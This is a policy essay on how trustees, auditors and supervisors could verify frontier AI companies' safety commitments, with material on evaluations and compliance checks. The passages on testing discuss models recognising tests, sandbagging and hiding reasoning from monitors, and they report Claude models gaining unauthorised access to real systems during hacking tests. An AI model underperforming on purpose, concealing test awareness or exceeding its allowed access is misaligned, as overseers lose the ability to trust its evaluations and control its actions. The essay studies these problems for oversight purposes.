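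Even a numerical limit can leave room for dispute over which models it covers. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A trustee would want the company to list in advance which models a limit covers.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Nobody had the authority to settle the question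 before the release. An AI trustee would need someone to ask what a commitment means, as a merger trustee can ask the European Commission.

An accountant could check whether a company has spent the resources it promised, but the promise needs to define its terms. If a company promised a tenth of its computing power to safety research, it could keep the promise by relabelling work it was already doing. Spending the resources also does not guarantee results, which may be why Anthropic promises to complete its security projects as well as pay for them.

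Standards of judgement cover the questions people care about most. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for its most capable models. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause various catastrophes, and concedes that developers may have very different views of what makes a risk assessment good. A trustee can confirm that an argument exists, that the right people read it and that someone answered their objections. Deciding whether the argument is strong takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree.

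Companies can make some of these standards easier to check by turning them into comparisons. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers system. A trustee could run the same attacks against the old and new filters and count how many succeed against each. This would show whether the filters had got worse, though it would not prove that they were good enough.

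Some statements in these documents are not commitments. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Anthropic calls its roadmap goals, including the dated one in the table, "not hard commitments". A trustee should list such statements separately, so nobody mistakes a missed goal for a breach.

### What the White House scores measured

Researchers have tried to check from the outside whether AI companies kept their eight 2023 commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements between the two.

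The companies scored 53% on average, with scores ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. They scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a zero whenever they could not find enough documentation. A company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would have scored the same as a company with no security. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and publishing too much about security can help thieves. A trustee could inspect the list of people with access to the model weights and report confidentially to an authority.

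Access would not have solved the problem of ambiguous wording. The two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements. One indicator was whether a company protects children. Meta earned the point by working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies scored highest on watermarking and similar labels for AI-generated media, averaging 92%, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. A trustee would need to be able to answer "not applicable" or "could not establish", which this scoring did not allow.

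### When a company rewrites the promise

Even a precise promise is hard to enforce if the company can replace it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

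Anthropic gives much the same reason as its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. It describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Opinions differ on whether this was a loss. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky recalls that one of the original aims was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by saying in advance which ones a more capable model would need. A threat to stop is weaker if the company can withdraw it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.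 GovAI's first point is persuasive for a voluntary policy, but less so for a promise made to an authority, which could have refused the change or asked for something in return.

Smaller revisions matter too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A trustee would have to check a model released on 20 May against version 3.2 and a model released a week later against version 3.3. Anthropic (2026) makes this fairly easy by posting its earlier versions with marked-up copies showing the changes.

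Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate policy for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It also kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, so a mandate should name the documents it covers and attach the exact text. As in a merger case, the company would need the authority's approval to weaken a promise, and the trustee could advise on the timing. A company can reasonably raise a threshold because the science has improved, but it should explain a change made a week before a model would have crossed the old threshold.

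### The design of a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues (2025) set out six choices for a third-party compliance review of a safety framework:

- who conducts the review;
- what information the reviewer can use;
- how the reviewer assesses compliance;
- what the public and other outsiders learn;
- how the findings affect the company's decisions on development and deployment;
- when reviews take place.

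For each choice they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach, so a company could start small and expand. They expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that the reviewer may leak secrets, that the work takes money and time, and that a bad result can damage the company's reputation. Practices from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

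Under a trusteeship, the mandate would settle most of these choices, but the parties would still have to agree, clause by clause, on how to assess compliance.

### A worked example

Suppose a company promises not to use any model internally until the head of safety testing has signed off on the results of a named hacking test. Anthropic has something comparable, since its August risk report includes a section on how it reviews models before deploying them internally.

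The trustee would first define the commitment's terms. A company saves many copies of a model during training, so the commitment must specify which of them count as separate models. "Internal use" could be defined as any request from outside the testing team, including requests from AI agents. The commitment must also specify the test's version number and settings, or the company could use an easier test.

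The trustee would then put the records for each model in order. For one imaginary model, they might look like this:

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | The test starts. | Log of the testing system |
| 4 March, 18:40 | The test ends. | Log of the testing system |
| 4 March, 22:15 | An engineer on another team sends the model a request. | Access log of the servers running the model |
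| 5 March, 11:05 | The head of safety testing signs the results. | Sign-off form and its editing history |

The company broke its promise by almost 13 hours. The final form contains a passed test and a valid signature, so the breach appears only when someone compares the form with the access log. The trustee would also check that the clocks on the two systems agreed and that nobody had changed the signature's date.

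Interviews would help explain what happened. The engineer might say that a manager had granted access early, which suggests that someone ignored the rule, or that the system let anyone in once the test finished, which suggests that nobody had built an access control to enforce it. The trustee would also ask the head of safety testing what she had read before signing. It would ask staff on several teams which models they had used that month, and check whether any were missing from the company's list.

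#### Why a sample can miss a breach

Now suppose the company used 40 models internally over the year and broke the rule for two of them. The trustee has time to examine only 10, chosen at random, which leaves 30 unexamined. It misses the problem only if both of the offending models are among those 30. The chance that the first one is among them is 30 out of 40. If it is, the chance that the second is there too is 29 out of 39. Multiplying the two gives the chance of missing both:

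30/40 × 29/39 = 870/1,560 ≈ 0.56

The trustee therefore has a 44% chance of finding at least one breach. Larger samples do better, but not by as much as one might hope:

| Models examined | Chance of missing both breaches | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 56% | 44% |
| 20 | 20/40 × 19/39 ≈ 24% | 76% |
| 31 | 9/40 × 8/39 ≈ 5% | 95% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |

Sampling is much better at catching frequent breaches than rare ones. If the company had broken the rule for 10 of the 40 models, a sample of 10 would find at least one breach 96% of the time. But a single dangerous model in internal use could do serious harm, so a trustee cannot ignore rare breaches.

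Complete logs matter more than the size of the sample. If the two untested models are missing from the company's log, the trustee will find no violations even if it examines all 38 others. The omission need not be deliberate, since a team that skips the test may well also skip the form that adds a model to the log.

The trustee should therefore build its own list from records the company keeps for other reasons, such as those of chip use, storage of model weights and permissions to use each model. Once the list is complete, a computer can compare the two times for all 40 models in seconds. The trustee can save sampling for slower work, such as interviews and repeating the tests.

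Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities, which it calls having "eyes on everything". These logs would make a trustee's job far easier, provided the company could not edit them without leaving a trace.

### Pacing commitments between rivals

The promises discussed so far concern one company at a time. A pacing commitment is different because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

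Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. If two developers agree to stop training larger models for six months and one secretly continues, it gains six months on the other. Each knows the other could do this, so even a company that wants to keep the deal may break it out of fear. Reliable proof that the other has stopped would remove much of that fear.

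Anthropic's policy includes commitments it will follow only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The company's chief executive calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

Companies can still take some steps alone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a new model to the public, but outsiders cannot see whether it is training a stronger one or using one internally. A trustee could check training and internal use only if the company had promised to limit them.

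#### What competition law says

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. EU law also prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, but exempts some that benefit consumers.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the American rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had made them safe. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

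- If each company decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract with one another to pause, a court could well treat it as an illegal limit on output.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.
- If a law requires the pause, the companies are obeying the law and do not break the Sherman Act.

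A shared trustee without a law behind it would resemble the mutual auditor. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the verification, duties to notify and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also help prove that the companies had an agreement. A trustee's mandate could therefore become the best evidence against the companies that signed it.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Even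 if federal regulators chose not to sue, state attorneys general could.

The threat of a lawsuit is real. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request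 "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could let the leading companies spend less on research without losing their lead.

A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests narrower changes. Congress could amend a law that protects joint research, which currently excludes limits on output, to cover temporary limits with a demonstrable link to a safety risk. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal before they act. Either approach could require a trustee to check that the companies had paused only what the authority approved and had not used their meetings to discuss prices or customers.

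#### How a shared trustee could keep secrets

Suppose an authority has lawfully approved a plan under which three developers keep every training run below a fixed amount of computing power for six months. The developers appoint one trustee, which has a separate contract and a separate team for each company. The teams apply the same definitions and read each company's records on its premises.

Each team checks only whether its assigned company stayed below the limit. The trustee sends its full findings to the authority on dates fixed in advance, but tells the companies only whether all three complied and, if not, which one did not. No company learns how close its rivals came to the limit, what they trained or how they trained it. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so competitors will sometimes trust the same outsider with their secrets.

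Short answers can still reveal something. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a company would learn that a rival had built a model with a particular dangerous ability, and might infer that a line of research was worth pursuing. The trustee could instead tell all the companies to pause work on models above a certain size without giving the reason, but the other companies would then find it harder to look for the same danger in their own models. The authority could see the evidence from all three, so it would be better placed than the trustee to decide how much to disclose.

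The trustee could vouch only for the companies that had given it access. If a fourth developer refused to join, or a foreign one advanced rapidly, the three participating companies might decide the deal was no longer worth keeping.

The companies would also have to choose what to limit, and the easiest quantity to check may not be the most useful. Records can show how much computing power a training run used, but a company with better methods could make rapid progress without exceeding the limit. A limit on the pace of progress would address the danger more directly. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a doubling of that pace that is plausibly due to automated research, but METR's range of plausible figures for Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 included values above and below that threshold. Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement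 of itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Such a law could remove the antitrust problem, but a trustee could enforce the limit only if the law defined a speed that can be measured more precisely than METR could measure Anthropic's pace.

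## How does judging an AI model differ from checking a competition remedy?

A monitoring trustee can confirm that a company has sold a factory by reading the signed contract and checking who now runs it. But to confirm that an AI model is below a dangerous level of ability, the trustee has to infer what the model could do from a limited number of tests. A single success can show that a model has an ability, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better test or more attempts might have succeeded. This is a problem because a company that wants to release a model usually has to show what the model cannot do.

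METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why a simple verdict can mislead. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk under review was low, but its reasons and reservations differed each time. A trustee who could only answer yes or no would have left them out.

### Hard judgements in merger cases

Competition trustees also face questions they can't answer by reading documents. While a business is up for sale, the trustee has to judge whether it could still survive and compete under a new owner. That depends on whether key staff will stay, how much the business relied on its seller and whether the buyer knows the industry. Trustees who lack the necessary knowledge can hire experts, as ING did when it brought in S-RM to track the flow of data inside Google.

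An AI trustee could hire experts too, but they would have few established methods for judging frontier models. Accountants have established ways to value a business and can compare it with others in the same industry. If a competition trustee wrongly approves a weak buyer, the mistake will probably show within a few years as the business loses customers, while a mistake about a model's dangerous ability might stay hidden until someone used it.

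### Why a test result can be wrong

#### Tests that bring out too little

A model's score depends partly on its instructions, its software tools and the number of attempts it gets. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts and can detect when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in 20 attempts and more than 99% in 100. A tester who allowed one attempt would probably report that the model could not do the task, but a criminal with the budget for 100 attempts would almost certainly get it to succeed.

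METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that whether an AI model can do a task can depend on the tester's budget. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete many software tasks of an hour or more with a much more expensive set-up, such as running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer. METR did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because such a set-up would be impractical.

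A commitment should therefore state how much effort the company will put into each test. A trustee could confirm from the records that the company had made that much effort, but would need expert advice to judge whether it was enough.

#### Models that recognise a test

Nobody knows how often models recognise a test and behave better because of it. In the limitations section of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

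Testers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this did not cover simple reasoning, and that noticing a test might be simple enough for the model to do without writing it down.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic considered this unlikely in Opus 4 because it had trained the model intensively for reliable performance, and because a model that seemed weak would get fewer opportunities to do harm. METR was less sure on both points, since the training might have concentrated on short tasks, and a model with bad goals might benefit from hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came.

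When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it checked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR's confidence depended partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about facts that could have made the results misleading. A trustee with access to training records could verify some of those answers.

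The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was live. A trustee could establish from network records that the connection was live. Deciding how far the incidents count against the models is much harder, because the tests required them to break into a simulated target.

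#### Tests that models have outgrown

Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows the limits of its abilities. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks.

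METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on seeing the model misread nuanced instructions and make poor choices on an open-ended research task, as well as on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgement was reasonable, but another expert could have weighed the same evidence differently. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

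Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that models have outgrown the company's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic kept its risk rating for that area at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

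Harder tests take time to build. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, so someone may have to spend a month on a month-long task before METR can be sure how hard it is. METR originally found that the length of task a model could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, making a test's tasks eight times longer would keep it useful for another 21 months (three doublings). If progress were twice as fast, the extra time would be less than 11 months.

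A mandate that named one fixed test could therefore become useless while still in force. But if the company could replace the test whenever it liked, it might choose an easier one, so the authority would have to approve each replacement, with advice from the trustee.

#### Thresholds in vague terms

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether a model had crossed a loosely worded threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions of Anthropic's threshold for AI's contribution to AI research. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

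These conditions don't specify how to measure "overall progress", how long a "sustained" period lasts or when AI began to contribute "much". Two analysts could therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether progress has doubled. If models now gain 30 points a year on some index, an analyst who compares this with an earlier period of 15 points a year gets a speed-up of 2.0, while one who chooses an earlier period of 18 points a year gets about 1.7.

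A trustee's findings also depend on which models they can examine. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A trustee who saw only released models would have got the lower figure.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it. Neither had obviously misread the policy. A trustee would have had to choose between their views or ask an authority to define the terms.

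### What METR's reviews found

#### October 2026: misalignment

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report about misaligned models causing catastrophic harm. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment was "very unlikely". It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

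The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

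METR's reasoning suggests that if the model's limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the next large improvement could raise the risk even if Anthropic kept every safeguard in place. An authority would want to know this before the next release. A yes-or-no report would have left it out, and someone who read only that METR agreed could easily have assumed that the safeguards were working.

#### November 2026: automated research

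METR had far more material when it reviewed the section on automated research as part of its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, though it thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

"Plausibly" is an honest answer that a yes-or-no report has no room for. To force it into one, the authority would need a rule about who has to prove what. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the autumn speed-up shows how much depends on this rule:

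- If stronger safeguards apply only once someone has shown that progress has doubled, the company does not yet have to act, because the true figure could be 1.3.
- If they apply unless the company can show that progress has not doubled, it has to act, because the true figure could be 3.

The second rule is safer, but it will sometimes make a company pay for safeguards it does not need yet. The authority should make that policy choice when it writes the mandate, rather than leave it to a trustee under pressure just before a release.

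#### A right answer with a weak argument

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the miscounted survey answer and also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before it was fully automated. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

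METR still agreed with Anthropic, based on evidence from after the release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic was therefore right about the risk, but it had not shown this in its report. If Anthropic had promised an authority to demonstrate low risk before releasing the model, the release might well have been a breach, even though no harm followed.

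#### Verdicts in degrees

METR's 2025 review suggests a better format. METR divided Anthropic's case into 16 claims and, for nearly all of them, rated the information and the reasoning separately before saying whether it agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It also classed each objection as minor, significant or critical. Only a critical objection was likely to change the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft listed six significant objections and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some in the meantime.

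METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence was essential to its conclusion. If a company's case for releasing a model depended on one hacking test, a trustee who knew this could concentrate on that test and warn the authority as soon as a newer model passed it.

### Should outsiders verify claims or produce evidence?

Ajeya Cotra warned in September 2026 that talk of verification came too early, partly because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead, because AI research might suddenly speed up.

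Cotra thinks that permanently reducing the risk will probably require industry-wide technical standards. To write them, people need to know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. Outside investigators should therefore begin by producing this evidence. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for ways to test them, instead of checking whether a company's statements are true.

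Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows what an open-ended investigation can find. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of model activity and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth. This led Anthropic to search about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. A trustee with a fixed list of commitments might never have asked for the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

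The natural reply to Cotra is that an outsider can verify a company's procedures even when nobody can verify that its models are safe. For example, a trustee can find out whether a filter was switched on without having a theory of AI risk. Dario Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, which SE Gyges quotes, includes verifying procedures as well as helping to assess alignment.

Failures of this simpler kind do happen. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company's chemical and biological weapons filters had a gap it didn't notice for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, that AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. The hacking incidents began with a wrong setting. Regular checks of filters, logs and network connections might have caught all of these problems much earlier, as a trustee might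 have caught Microsoft's missing browser screen.

The reply is weaker where a procedure depends on a scientific judgement. If a company promises extra safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold, a trustee must decide whether the model crossed it to determine whether the safeguards were due. A promise to run the same checks on every model avoids this problem, but a company could fully keep that promise even if the checks were useless.

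Cotra still calls verification a valuable role for outsiders to aim for. In practice, it competes with open-ended work for the few researchers who can investigate a frontier model, and they should not spend their time comparing timestamps. Most procedural checks do not need these researchers, so an authority could give those checks to staff with ordinary auditing skills and reserve the researchers for open-ended work.

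### Keeping up with new models

Under the European schedule of monthly reports, the Commission might not learn of an event on 1 March until 15 April, unless the trustee suspects a breach. The gap between new models can be almost as short. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that.

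Monthly reports could keep up with that pace if they covered only procedures. Judging a model takes much longer, as the history of Anthropic's August risk report shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date, which determines the models in the report | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section | 97 |
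| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the automated research section | 113 |

Anthropic released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 between the first and last of these dates. METR's findings about the July models were still useful but came too late to affect those two releases. METR's report on four AI companies covered 16 February to 16 March and appeared in May. The document under review can also change. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

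Letting a judgement cover later models that are similar enough can save time. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report defined which future models its argument applied to, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was among them after seeing confidential details of how it differed from Opus 4. This works for small updates but is riskier for a much larger model since, as Anthropic warns, relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

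An authority could also delay a release until the trustee had finished. Procedural checks might take only days. A study as thorough as METR's eleven-week assessment would have taken longer than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, so the authority would have to reserve such studies for the largest jumps in ability or let the trustee start during training.

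## Would auditors or resident inspectors do the job better?

A government could also check AI companies through private auditors who return every year, its own examiners working at the company, or private verifiers it licenses. Each of these could cover every large developer under the same rules, whereas a monitoring trustee covers one company that has made particular promises. Examiners would also have more power than a trustee, because they could order changes as well as report problems. But a government would need legislation to impose any of the three on an unwilling company, and the first American laws on auditors and verifiers will have little effect before 2028.

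### Audits at four levels of assurance

Supporters of auditing argue that AI companies cannot earn the public's trust through openness alone, because many details of their safety and security work are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI wrote with 47 others, proposes a similar system for AI. Some of the 47 work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

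These auditors would judge adequacy as well as compliance, by comparing a company's practices with regulations, industry best practices and its own policies. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them:

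- **AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1)** is the best that current practice achieves. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess its risks more broadly. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
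- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

A trustee's reports could carry the same labels. If PwC's reports on Facebook had carried one, readers would have known how much of the evidence came from Facebook itself. A trustee using today's methods probably couldn't rule out a careful deception either, whatever its legal powers.

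Brundage and his co-authors also want each audit finding to list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the company has changed a model. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with extra reviews after major releases and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. With this system, readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic's July models would have known when the findings no longer applied, though the reviews would not have been quicker.

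The proposal itself warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Its main safeguard is a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first American state to make such audits compulsory, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

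The auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's main duties. The company must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks it has assessed from its internal use of models;
- avoid materially false statements about these risks or about its compliance.

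The audit report must describe any material departures from these duties, assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

The developer chooses the auditor without needing state approval, and nothing in the Act stops it from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with experts in frontier AI safety. Its fee cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define that phrase, so a court might have to decide whether it covers METR's free use of Anthropic's models or Accenture's business alliance with Anthropic.

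The audit differs most from a trusteeship in who sees the results. An Illinois auditor reports to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The attorney general can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. The redactions must protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or be necessary to comply with another law, and the developer must normally explain them. A company cannot lawfully remove a finding just because it is embarrassing, but it first decides what the state can read. In a European merger case, the trustee sends its full report directly to the Commission.

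Under the Illinois law, only the attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but it can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The first audits may not find much, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day.

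### Examiners who can give orders

A bank examiner has broader access than most auditors and, unlike a trustee, can tell the company what to do. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as combining two powers. Supervisors can gather information at any time by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at all levels. They can then use their own judgement to decide whether to give informal advice, require changes or delay a product.

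A trustee with a good mandate might see much of the same information as an examiner, but an examiner can also act on dangers that the developer's commitments don't cover. If examiners found that a developer was letting AI agents handle sensitive systems without monitoring, they could require monitoring immediately, while a trustee could at most report the problem.

Wills would ban AI developers from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. The supervisors would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices between companies. If they later found serious risks, they could delay releases, require changes to a model or revoke a company's licence. This would give the government the kind of leverage the European Commission has over companies waiting to merge.

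The threat of punishment matters even if supervisors rarely carry it out. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threat keeps supervisors from becoming "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". The essay also points out that the Federal Reserve focuses more on whether a bank has strong processes for managing risk than on the risks themselves. An AI examiner who did the same would avoid some of the hardest judgements about what a model can do, but might approve a company whose careful process had reached the wrong answer.

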